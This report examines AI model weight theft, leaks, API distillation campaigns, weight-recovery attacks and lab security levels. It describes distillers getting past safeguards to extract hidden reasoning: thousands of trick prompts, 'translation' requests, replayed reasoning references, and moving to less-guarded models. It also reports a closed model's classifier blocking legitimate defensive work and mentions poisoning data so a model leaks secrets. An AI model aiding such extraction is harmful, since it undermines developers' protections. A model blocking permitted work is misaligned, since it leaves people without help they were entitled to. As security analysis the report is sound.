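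Removing dangerous material from the training data may leave a model with less dangerous knowledge to draw out later. Casper and colleagues report that in some experiments, filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and the reduction lasted through a good deal of retraining. However, filtering gpt-oss's data did not work. A filtered model could also answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it the relevant textbook or paper.

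### What a private thief can borrow

A private thief, such as an intelligence agency, can use any method that others have published. It can read *s1*, copy the training recipe and try it on a stolen model. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by independent experts, developers of closed models also often adopt techniques that began in open ones.

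The thief cannot learn from other people's experience with the stolen model itself. Suppose the model's answers turn to nonsense after 50,000 tokens. Users of an open model would post the error and perhaps the settings that caused it, and someone would probably recognise the problem. The thief could ask about a similar open model, but a detailed question might reveal the structure of the stolen one.

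A thief who keeps the weights private cannot pool work with strangers. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that removed safeguards from models and at least 1,011 that compressed and republished the results. Only about a quarter of the accounts that removed safeguards also did the compressing and republishing, and the two groups showed no sign of coordinating. They can divide the work this way because the files are public. A thief who did the same would have to give each helper a copy of the weights.

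Nor can the thief use competition between commercial hosts to get cheap inference, since it would have to hand them the files.

How much a thief loses by working alone depends on its resources. The 100 people that RAND assumes for a standard state operation could write the software and make the few model variants they need. A small criminal group may have nobody who can adapt an inference program to an unfamiliar network. Public support therefore helps users with few resources the most and major intelligence agencies the least.

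### What appeared after the LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 shows that much of this support can appear without the developer's consent. On 10 March, a week after the download link appeared on 4chan, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that compresses the model's weights to 4 bits each and runs it on an ordinary laptop. Within days, others were running the smallest version, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card.

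Researchers and volunteers began fine-tuning LLaMA almost at once. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. They published their examples and code but at first withheld the weights because of Meta's licence. Volunteers used the published material to make their own versions. At the end of the month, a team led from Berkeley released Vicuna as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, to respect the same licence. Anyone who had LLaMA, legally or not, could add these differences to its weights to get the full model.

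Versions without safeguards soon appeared too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 42 new ones on Hugging Face in April 2023, the month after the leak, and 872 in March 2025. Most of that growth cannot be due to the leak, because Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023 and many other open models followed. Llama was the most common architecture among these versions, but both the leaked model and later open models use it.

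Meta's licence for the first LLaMA held back commercial use by allowing only research, so large cloud companies had no right to sell access to the model. Meta permitted most businesses to use Llama 2, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it from its launch.

LLaMA also had advantages that a leaked model from OpenAI or Anthropic would lack. Meta had published code for running it and a paper describing its architecture, and many researchers had legal copies and could discuss it openly. It was also small. At 4 bits, the smallest version's weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes and the largest version's about 33. A leaked model with several trillion parameters would need a server, which means far fewer volunteers could run it, test it and fix the software for it. A host with enough accelerators would probably be a company that the developer could sue.

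| | Open release | Public leak | Private theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference software | Developer, companies and volunteers | Volunteers | The thief's engineers |
| Compressed copies | Often available at release | Volunteers, probably within weeks | The thief makes its own |
| Hosting | Many competing companies | Small or anonymous hosts, if any | The thief's own or secretly rented hardware |
| Fine-tuned versions | Companies, universities and volunteers | Mostly volunteers | The thief makes its own |
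| Help with problems | Public guides and forums | Public forums | Guides to similar open models |

The entries for a public leak are based on a small model like LLaMA. A leak of a very large model might be more like a theft by many separate actors, each of whom has to find hardware to run it. Even then, anyone could write software for the model or publish a smaller model trained on its answers, and a private theft would allow neither.

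### Defenders, researchers and ordinary firms

The people who adapt open models also make them useful for defence. Hugging Face used open models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to CBS News, it did so because the safeguards on advanced closed models, such as Claude Opus and Fable, had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked the work.

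A closed developer could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but any organisation it had not approved before an attack would lose time during it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of release decisions to show that early access for a selected group can replace broad access only if that group resembles the whole range of organisations exposed to attack. As the model's assumption about how well defenders use AI goes from low to high, the share of cases in which an open release with safeguards comes out best rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent. When misuse is more severe, the best policy in the model is to give defenders a head start and publish later. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements of real attacks.

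Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which was close to the leading models at its release. Such work can also help defenders understand closed models, if developers built them with similar methods.

Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence of what advanced open models are worth to businesses. They rely partly on GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. The count does not show how many of them run on open weights.

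## Distillation through a provider's API

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a standard technique. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's closed model through its API on a large scale, against the competitor's terms of use and often through false accounts.

### From prompts to a trained student

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The work has four steps:

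1. The developer chooses prompts, such as programming tasks, in the areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted. A program can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and another model can grade the rest.
4. It continues training the student on the prompts and answers that remain.

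*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese documents and describes a typical example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

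A teacher model can also help train a student without writing text for it to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers who use a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or grade their own model's attempts at a task. The companies accused in 2026 allegedly did all of these things, so "distillation" in that dispute covers more than imitation.

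Developers can train a student to imitate a teacher in two ways. The original method, from 2015, makes the student match the teacher's full probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* in its vocabulary, and the student assigns its own probability *q*(*v*). Training reduces

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

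The other method uses only the text. If the teacher wrote the token *y*, training reduces

−log *q*(*y*)

which simply makes that token more likely. Suppose that after the word "Profits" the teacher gives "fell" a 60 per cent chance, "dropped" 30 per cent and "rose" 10 per cent. With the full probabilities, the student learns from one example that "dropped" is a good alternative. With the text, it sees a single word, probably "fell". Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, the second formula equals the first, so both methods aim at the same result. But the text carries much less information per example. Kimi K2 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so it produces about 160,000 probabilities for every token it writes.

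A closed model's customers can normally use only the second method. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert explains that commercial services don't reveal the information the original method requires. Some have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary. Someone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of every token.

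### What the student learns

In 2023, Stanford trained Alpaca, one of the first attempts to imitate ChatGPT, on examples written by an OpenAI model. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) tested this approach on open models of up to 13 billion parameters, using as many as 150 million tokens of training data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters often judged the resulting models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but still got many facts wrong.

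Student models now start from much stronger base models, and their training examples often include the teacher's reasoning. In *s1*, a Qwen model improved after training on reasoning from Google's Gemini. The same approach works for tool use. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the coordinating.

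Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a student model that learned general reasoning from a leading model also became more useful in biology and hacking, even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic gives no test scores for this, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

The teacher's safeguards transfer less reliably. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep them. Anthropic expects models made through unauthorised distillation to lack the protections of the original (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, February 2026).

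Even good answers from a teacher model can fail to improve a student model, and Lambert has seen some teachers' answers make students worse for no obvious reason. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that the leading open projects have struggled to replace older teachers with the strongest new models, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Distillation can also transfer useless habits. For example, some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text.

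### Recovering weights through an API

Recovering the teacher's weights from its answers is a different attack from distillation, and researchers have done this only for a small part of a model.

Carlini and colleagues published the best-known example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in 2024. They targeted the final layer, which turns a list of a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because all the scores depend on so few numbers, someone who collects enough scores can work out the layer, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Doing this for two small OpenAI models cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

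In a large model, this layer holds very few of the weights. Kimi K2 uses 7,168 internal numbers at that point, so its final layer has about

7,168 × 160,000 = 1.15 billion weights

or 0.1 per cent of its one trillion parameters. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the rest of a leading language model through its API.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely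 a supplement".

The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than directing them. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but none instructs companies to distil American models.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but the original R1 can't have learned from it. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download. These inconsistencies don't undermine the general accusation, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher model was used to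 train which student.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud companies.

China has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. That defence covers the technique in general but does not address the allegations about false accounts. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

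### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to other Chinese model providers and university laboratories.

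Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The June figure in the next table comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by SCSP, another American think tank.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | February |
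| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | September |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | September |

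The periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the rows together would not give an accurate total. SCSP also cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records that outsiders can't examine. In February, some of those records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

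Some exchanges may also never have been used as training examples. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, such as building its training systems.

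### Billions of tokens against trillions

Distilled data looks minor by volume. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. Lambert estimated that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would mean Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens up to February. Even the upper figure is less than 3 per cent of V3's original training data.

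The September counts weaken this comparison. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26 per cent of what V3 trained on. That probably far overstates the amount of useful text, because an agent resends most of its earlier conversation with every request. Even so, "billions" may understate the size of the largest campaigns.

Fine-tuning is a better comparison, because developers use most distilled answers at that stage. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. If the companies had divided the extracted tokens equally, each would have received 50 to 133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times as many. CNAS overstates this difference as "orders of magnitude". The shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

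A small dataset can matter at this stage because the student is mainly learning which of its existing abilities to use and in what order, such as planning before it writes code and then testing the result. Every example also concerns the skill the developer wants to improve, while the original training text covers topics from across the internet.

Good examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. In 64 attempts, it has a 6 per cent chance of solving it at least once. If training on a few thousand distilled solutions raises the chance per attempt to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises to 96 per cent, and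 reinforcement learning can build on that success.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Amodei makes a more limited claim, that distillation brings Chinese models within months of the American frontier but not level with it. In the reply that Anthropic published in July, he reasons that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so Chinese companies can build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

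Several people who build models think that even this gives distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, makes the most direct criticism. It argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A teacher's answers help at the start but are not essential. DeepSeek showed this in its original R1 paper by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning. That version trained less efficiently and was slightly odd, but it worked. The researcher thinks the harder problems are building varied tasks and grading answers reliably, which a company has to solve for itself.

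Lambert broadly agrees. He wrote in February that distillation was not crucial to fine-tuning these companies' models, and later that it was becoming less important as reinforcement learning grew. He thinks it helps most when a model enters a new field. He gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A first set of good answers could give a Chinese developer a starting point, but the developer would still have much work to do before its model could compete.

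The two sides also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies write that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The public evidence is inconclusive. Fable 5 appeared only weeks before Moonshot published K3's weights, so Moonshot had little time to make extensive use of its data, although a developer can add fine-tuning data near the end of training.

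CNAS argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if these campaigns did not benefit them. This is a good reason to think distillation helps the companies, but not to think they depend on it. The Zyphra researcher points out that the alternative is to pay human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do, which costs much more. A company might therefore distil just to save money. CNAS answers a version of this point by noting that China's industry for such expert data is underdeveloped, but the researcher expects it would grow quickly if companies needed it. Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, also predicts that losing distillation would set companies back only temporarily, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

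Benchmark results also cannot show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. SCSP's chart shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November. Distillation could have helped narrow the gap at first, but so could better engineering, and SCSP does not try to separate the two. A direct test would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of a leading model, and only the Chinese developers have the data.

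Amodei's claim that distillation can't let China catch up is also less certain than it sounds. A student model can sometimes overtake its teacher, though a company that waits for a competitor's model, collects its answers and then trains on them will usually finish behind. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus inside the company. Amodei's stronger argument is that a developer with far fewer chips will struggle to do enough reinforcement learning to pull ahead, however good its starting examples are.

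Everyone in this dispute has an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both build models using distillation, which those controls might restrict. The evidence supports the claim that distillation saves Chinese developers money and probably some months in particular fields. It does not show how many months, or whether the gap would be much wider without distillation.

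### From a closed model to an open one

Several of the accused companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish their weights. If a company trains an open model partly on Claude's answers, some of what Claude can do becomes available to anyone who downloads that model, even though nobody has stolen Claude's weights. The public gets only an imitation of Claude, and later, but Anthropic cannot withdraw it.

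Hacking may be the clearest case. Anthropic reports that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking challenges from public records of software flaws, collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much the collected solutions contributed to GLM-5.3's top ranking among open models on Epoch's cyber index. But if they helped, the closed developers contributed to a public hacking capability that they would not have released themselves.

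CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has extracted a capability, others can freely distil it from that developer's open model. An open model is easier to distil from than a closed one because users need no false accounts, can read its full reasoning and can calculate all its output probabilities. American companies can do the same. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. It could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, a small part of Claude's capabilities may have reached Inkling too, but nobody has traced a capability all the way from Claude to Inkling.

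### Defences

American companies do not sell access to these models in China, so a distiller there needs an account that hides its location. Most get one through a *transfer station*, a reseller that buys or steals access to American models and passes on its customers' requests. Transfer stations are ordinary businesses in China. CNAS found one seller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions, and another that lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses.

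Providers can demand proof of identity and watch for unusual activity, such as an account that is active around the clock. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 requests per account per day, or one every 100 seconds, which should stand out. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts and ten days, fewer than six per account per day. No limit on individual accounts could stop a campaign like that without also stopping ordinary customers. Banning accounts also works only briefly. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

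A provider may also not see the requests at all. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. If a distiller divides its requests among several such services, each company sees only part of the pattern. The agencies therefore want companies to share information, but CNAS reports that the companies are unsure whether competition and privacy law allows it.

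Leading providers show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train a student model on answers without that text, so distillers work hard to get it. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

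Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a more basic weakness. Claude's API returned a coded reference to the model's hidden reasoning so that Claude could continue a conversation later. The two companies saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations. Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to change earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI had a similar problem. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint found a flaw that let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another.

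Providers can also give suspected distillers worse answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the agencies' suggestions, which include shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style, and an undisclosed switch to a weaker model. They can also add controlled noise to every answer, but this makes the model less accurate for everyone.

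Honest customers may get the worse answers too. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 distillers and 9,900 honest customers. Those customers might include safety researchers, who often send large numbers of repetitive prompts. The agencies recommend that providers tell these researchers when they change the model. They also report that some distillers already check the quality of the answers for signs of tampering.

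Blocking particular subjects partly worked against Z.ai, which first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other laboratory's model, which its staff thought had weaker protection. One company's safeguards therefore do little if a competitor sells a similar model without them.

The trade in logs is harder to stop because the original requests come from real users and look like ordinary use to the provider. Some transfer stations and other intermediaries save their customers' conversations with Claude or GPT and sell them to developers. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations. A buyer gets realistic examples of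 what people ask for, but it can't choose the prompts and may have to search through many irrelevant conversations. If the provider closes a reseller's account, buyers still have the transcripts they already bought.

A provider can avoid most of these problems by not offering a model to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which it gave only to selected partners. But the provider then loses the revenue from customers who would have paid for access, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to its models soon.

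## Whether open release changes the incentive to spy on laboratories

Nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. Open release may also change how much a spy agency wants the models that laboratories keep private. An agency that already has a model nearly as good may lose interest in the private ones, or it may try harder to steal them because the race has become closer.

### The thief's choice

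A thief compares the model it could steal with the best one it already has, which may be its own or one it downloaded. If *s* is the chance that the operation succeeds, the expected gain is

*s* × (value of the target − value of the best model the thief has) − cost

The cost includes money and staff, hacking tools that become useless if the victim discovers them, and diplomatic damage.

The gap between models is easiest to measure in months. Suppose a laboratory's best model is six months ahead of the best open one, and a thief has nothing better than the open one. Stealing the laboratory's model would advance the thief by six months. If another developer then publishes a model only two months behind the laboratory's, the theft would advance the thief by only two months.

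Whether this deters the thief depends on how much a month is worth to them. The next table uses invented figures for a theft attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success and a cost of $200 million.

| Value of one month's lead | Expected gain at six months | Expected gain at two months |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | −$100 million |
| $1 billion | $2.8 billion | $800 million |

At this cost, the release changes the decision only for a state that values a month at between $67 million and $200 million. If the operation cost only $10 million, RAND's budget for a standard state operation, the range would be about $3 million to $10 million. A government that considers AI vital to its security probably values a month at more than that, so it would still try to steal the weights.

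Even then, a smaller gain could make theft less common. The most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations at once, and they might choose to target a weapons manufacturer rather than gain two months of AI progress. Waiting two months for an open model also carries no risk of exposure.

States do use openly released models. Just Security cites a November 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. This supports the assumption that a free model can meet some of a military's needs, but nobody has shown that China tried to steal fewer models as a result.

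According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers promise to protect their most capable models from theft, but they may exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### How much a release narrows the gap

How much a thief would gain by stealing a closed model depends on what the thief wants to do with it. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for website programming within a day of being announced on 16 July 2026. A thief who wanted a model for that work would have had little reason to steal Fable 5. Lawfare reported that K3 came second and third on two broader rankings, and Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. For hacking, a stolen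 model might have put the thief several months ahead, since Epoch estimated in October that the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

The effect of open release also depends on who the thief is. A Chinese agency could probably have used K3 even if Moonshot had never published it, so the release likely changed Russia's options more than China's.

A single release only temporarily narrows the gap between open and closed models. If closed models keep improving and nobody publishes anything better, a two-month gap becomes a six-month gap after four months. Any deterrent effect on spying therefore requires a steady supply of strong open models, many of which now come from China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights.

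### Why release may not reduce spying

The laboratory's next model remains a target. The Cipher Brief predicts that laboratories' internal models will become more attractive to Chinese spies as China closes the gap, partly because some of these models will help with AI research. If the internal model is three months ahead of the one on sale, the release in the earlier example reduces the gain from stealing it from nine months to five, or by 44 per cent instead of 67. A spy with lasting access to the laboratory could also copy the model after this one.

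A closer race might make each month gained by theft more valuable. Suppose a government believes that the first country to automate AI research will gain a lasting advantage. If its laboratories are far behind, one stolen model may not help it win, but if open models have already brought them close, a theft could put them ahead. For the incentive to stay as strong as before, each month would have to be worth three times as much if open models cut the gap from six months to two, or 1.8 times as much if they cut it from nine to five. That could happen late in such a race, but it seems less likely while companies are mainly competing for customers.

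A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, points out that the value of winning also depends on how long the winner stays ahead. If the loser can quickly steal the winning model, winning is worth less and losing is less serious. Better security could therefore encourage states to race, although the post presents this only as a possibility.

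Reliable open release would weaken the incentive to race in the same way that easy theft would, because the loser could download the winning model. The loser would then have less reason to steal a model. But open release has these effects only if developers publish their most important models, and Meta has said that it may withhold some of its own.

Developers that plan to publish a model may also guard it less carefully beforehand. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, so anyone who stole them in between would have had them at most 11 days early. That gave Moonshot little reason to spend heavily on protecting them, or a spy on stealing them. But a developer might cancel a release if its last tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would then have to keep secret weights that it had never protected properly. The European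 code addresses this by requiring developers to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them.

### Methods that stay secret

Open releases rarely include the training data and code, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. Technical papers reveal some of the methods, but a competitor may still want to know how the developer cleaned its data or which experiments failed.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights, which it defines as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. These insights may concern the original training, later fine-tuning, or ways to run a finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and chips.

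Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief with methods from a year ahead would need only about a third as much computing power. This is an upper estimate of the saving from theft, because researchers publish many of these methods. The thief also needs enough chips, data and engineers to use them.

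Open weights can reduce the resources needed to use a stolen training method. A small group could not use a stolen recipe to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it might apply a stolen fine-tuning method to a model it had downloaded. Open release could therefore make fine-tuning secrets more attractive to steal, while making closed weights less attractive. The recipe for a released model's original training may also be worth less to someone content to download the finished model.

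Insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that someone could give away an idea like the attention mechanism, one of the most valuable behind modern language models, in an overheard phone call. Other insights are harder to steal because they depend on tens of thousands of lines of code.

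The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier one. It takes 38 from the study of weights and adds six:

- drawing information out of employees in casual conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside
- reading over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets

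RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and collected views from 20 experts, half of them remotely. The workshop participants were most concerned about methods that work through people. They noted that AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not realise which details are secret. The experts also judged that even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the study is more reliable on how insights leak than on how much they are worth.

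Each of RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) requires the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding level, plus others for insights.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
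| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Separate compartments with code names, no personal devices, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, strict travel rules, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

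The study follows an imaginary data researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how another team's training method responds to different data. At ISL1 she can open the other team's files. At ISL3 she gets only a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the other team, and two of its members prepare the summary for a security officer to review. The higher levels would greatly reduce what a spy could learn by recruiting Dr Chen, but they would also reduce what she could learn from her colleagues.

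A laboratory might reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A state would then probably find the insights much easier to steal than the weights, whether or not the laboratory published some of its models.

### Evidence from known cases

In known cases such as Linwei Ding's at Google and the 2023 breach at OpenAI, the thieves copied chip designs and other technical knowledge but are not known to have taken weights. Both thefts ended by mid-2023, well before open models came close to the leading closed ones, so they cannot show how spies respond when open models are nearly as capable. Weights may also have been stolen without the public learning of it.

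More recent evidence from distillation suggests that strong open models did not end the demand for what closed ones can do. In April 2026 the US State Department told its diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about the extraction and distillation of American models, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic reported large distillation campaigns through July, some by companies that publish leading open models themselves.

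Distillation is far cheaper and less risky than breaking into a laboratory, so a much smaller gain can justify it. A company might pay for millions of a model's answers to save a few weeks of work, even if a spy agency would not steal a model to save the same few weeks.

The clearest change after a strong open release was in how one laboratory protected itself. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays the report's claim that this work sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and let employees see only the projects they had clearance for. Keeping systems offline protects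 weights, while limiting access to projects mainly protects methods.

OpenAI's tighter security does not clearly show that open release makes theft harder by prompting competitors to protect their models. OpenAI had begun tightening its security in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The company was alarmed in January 2025 because it suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it might have been just as alarmed if DeepSeek's model had been closed. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

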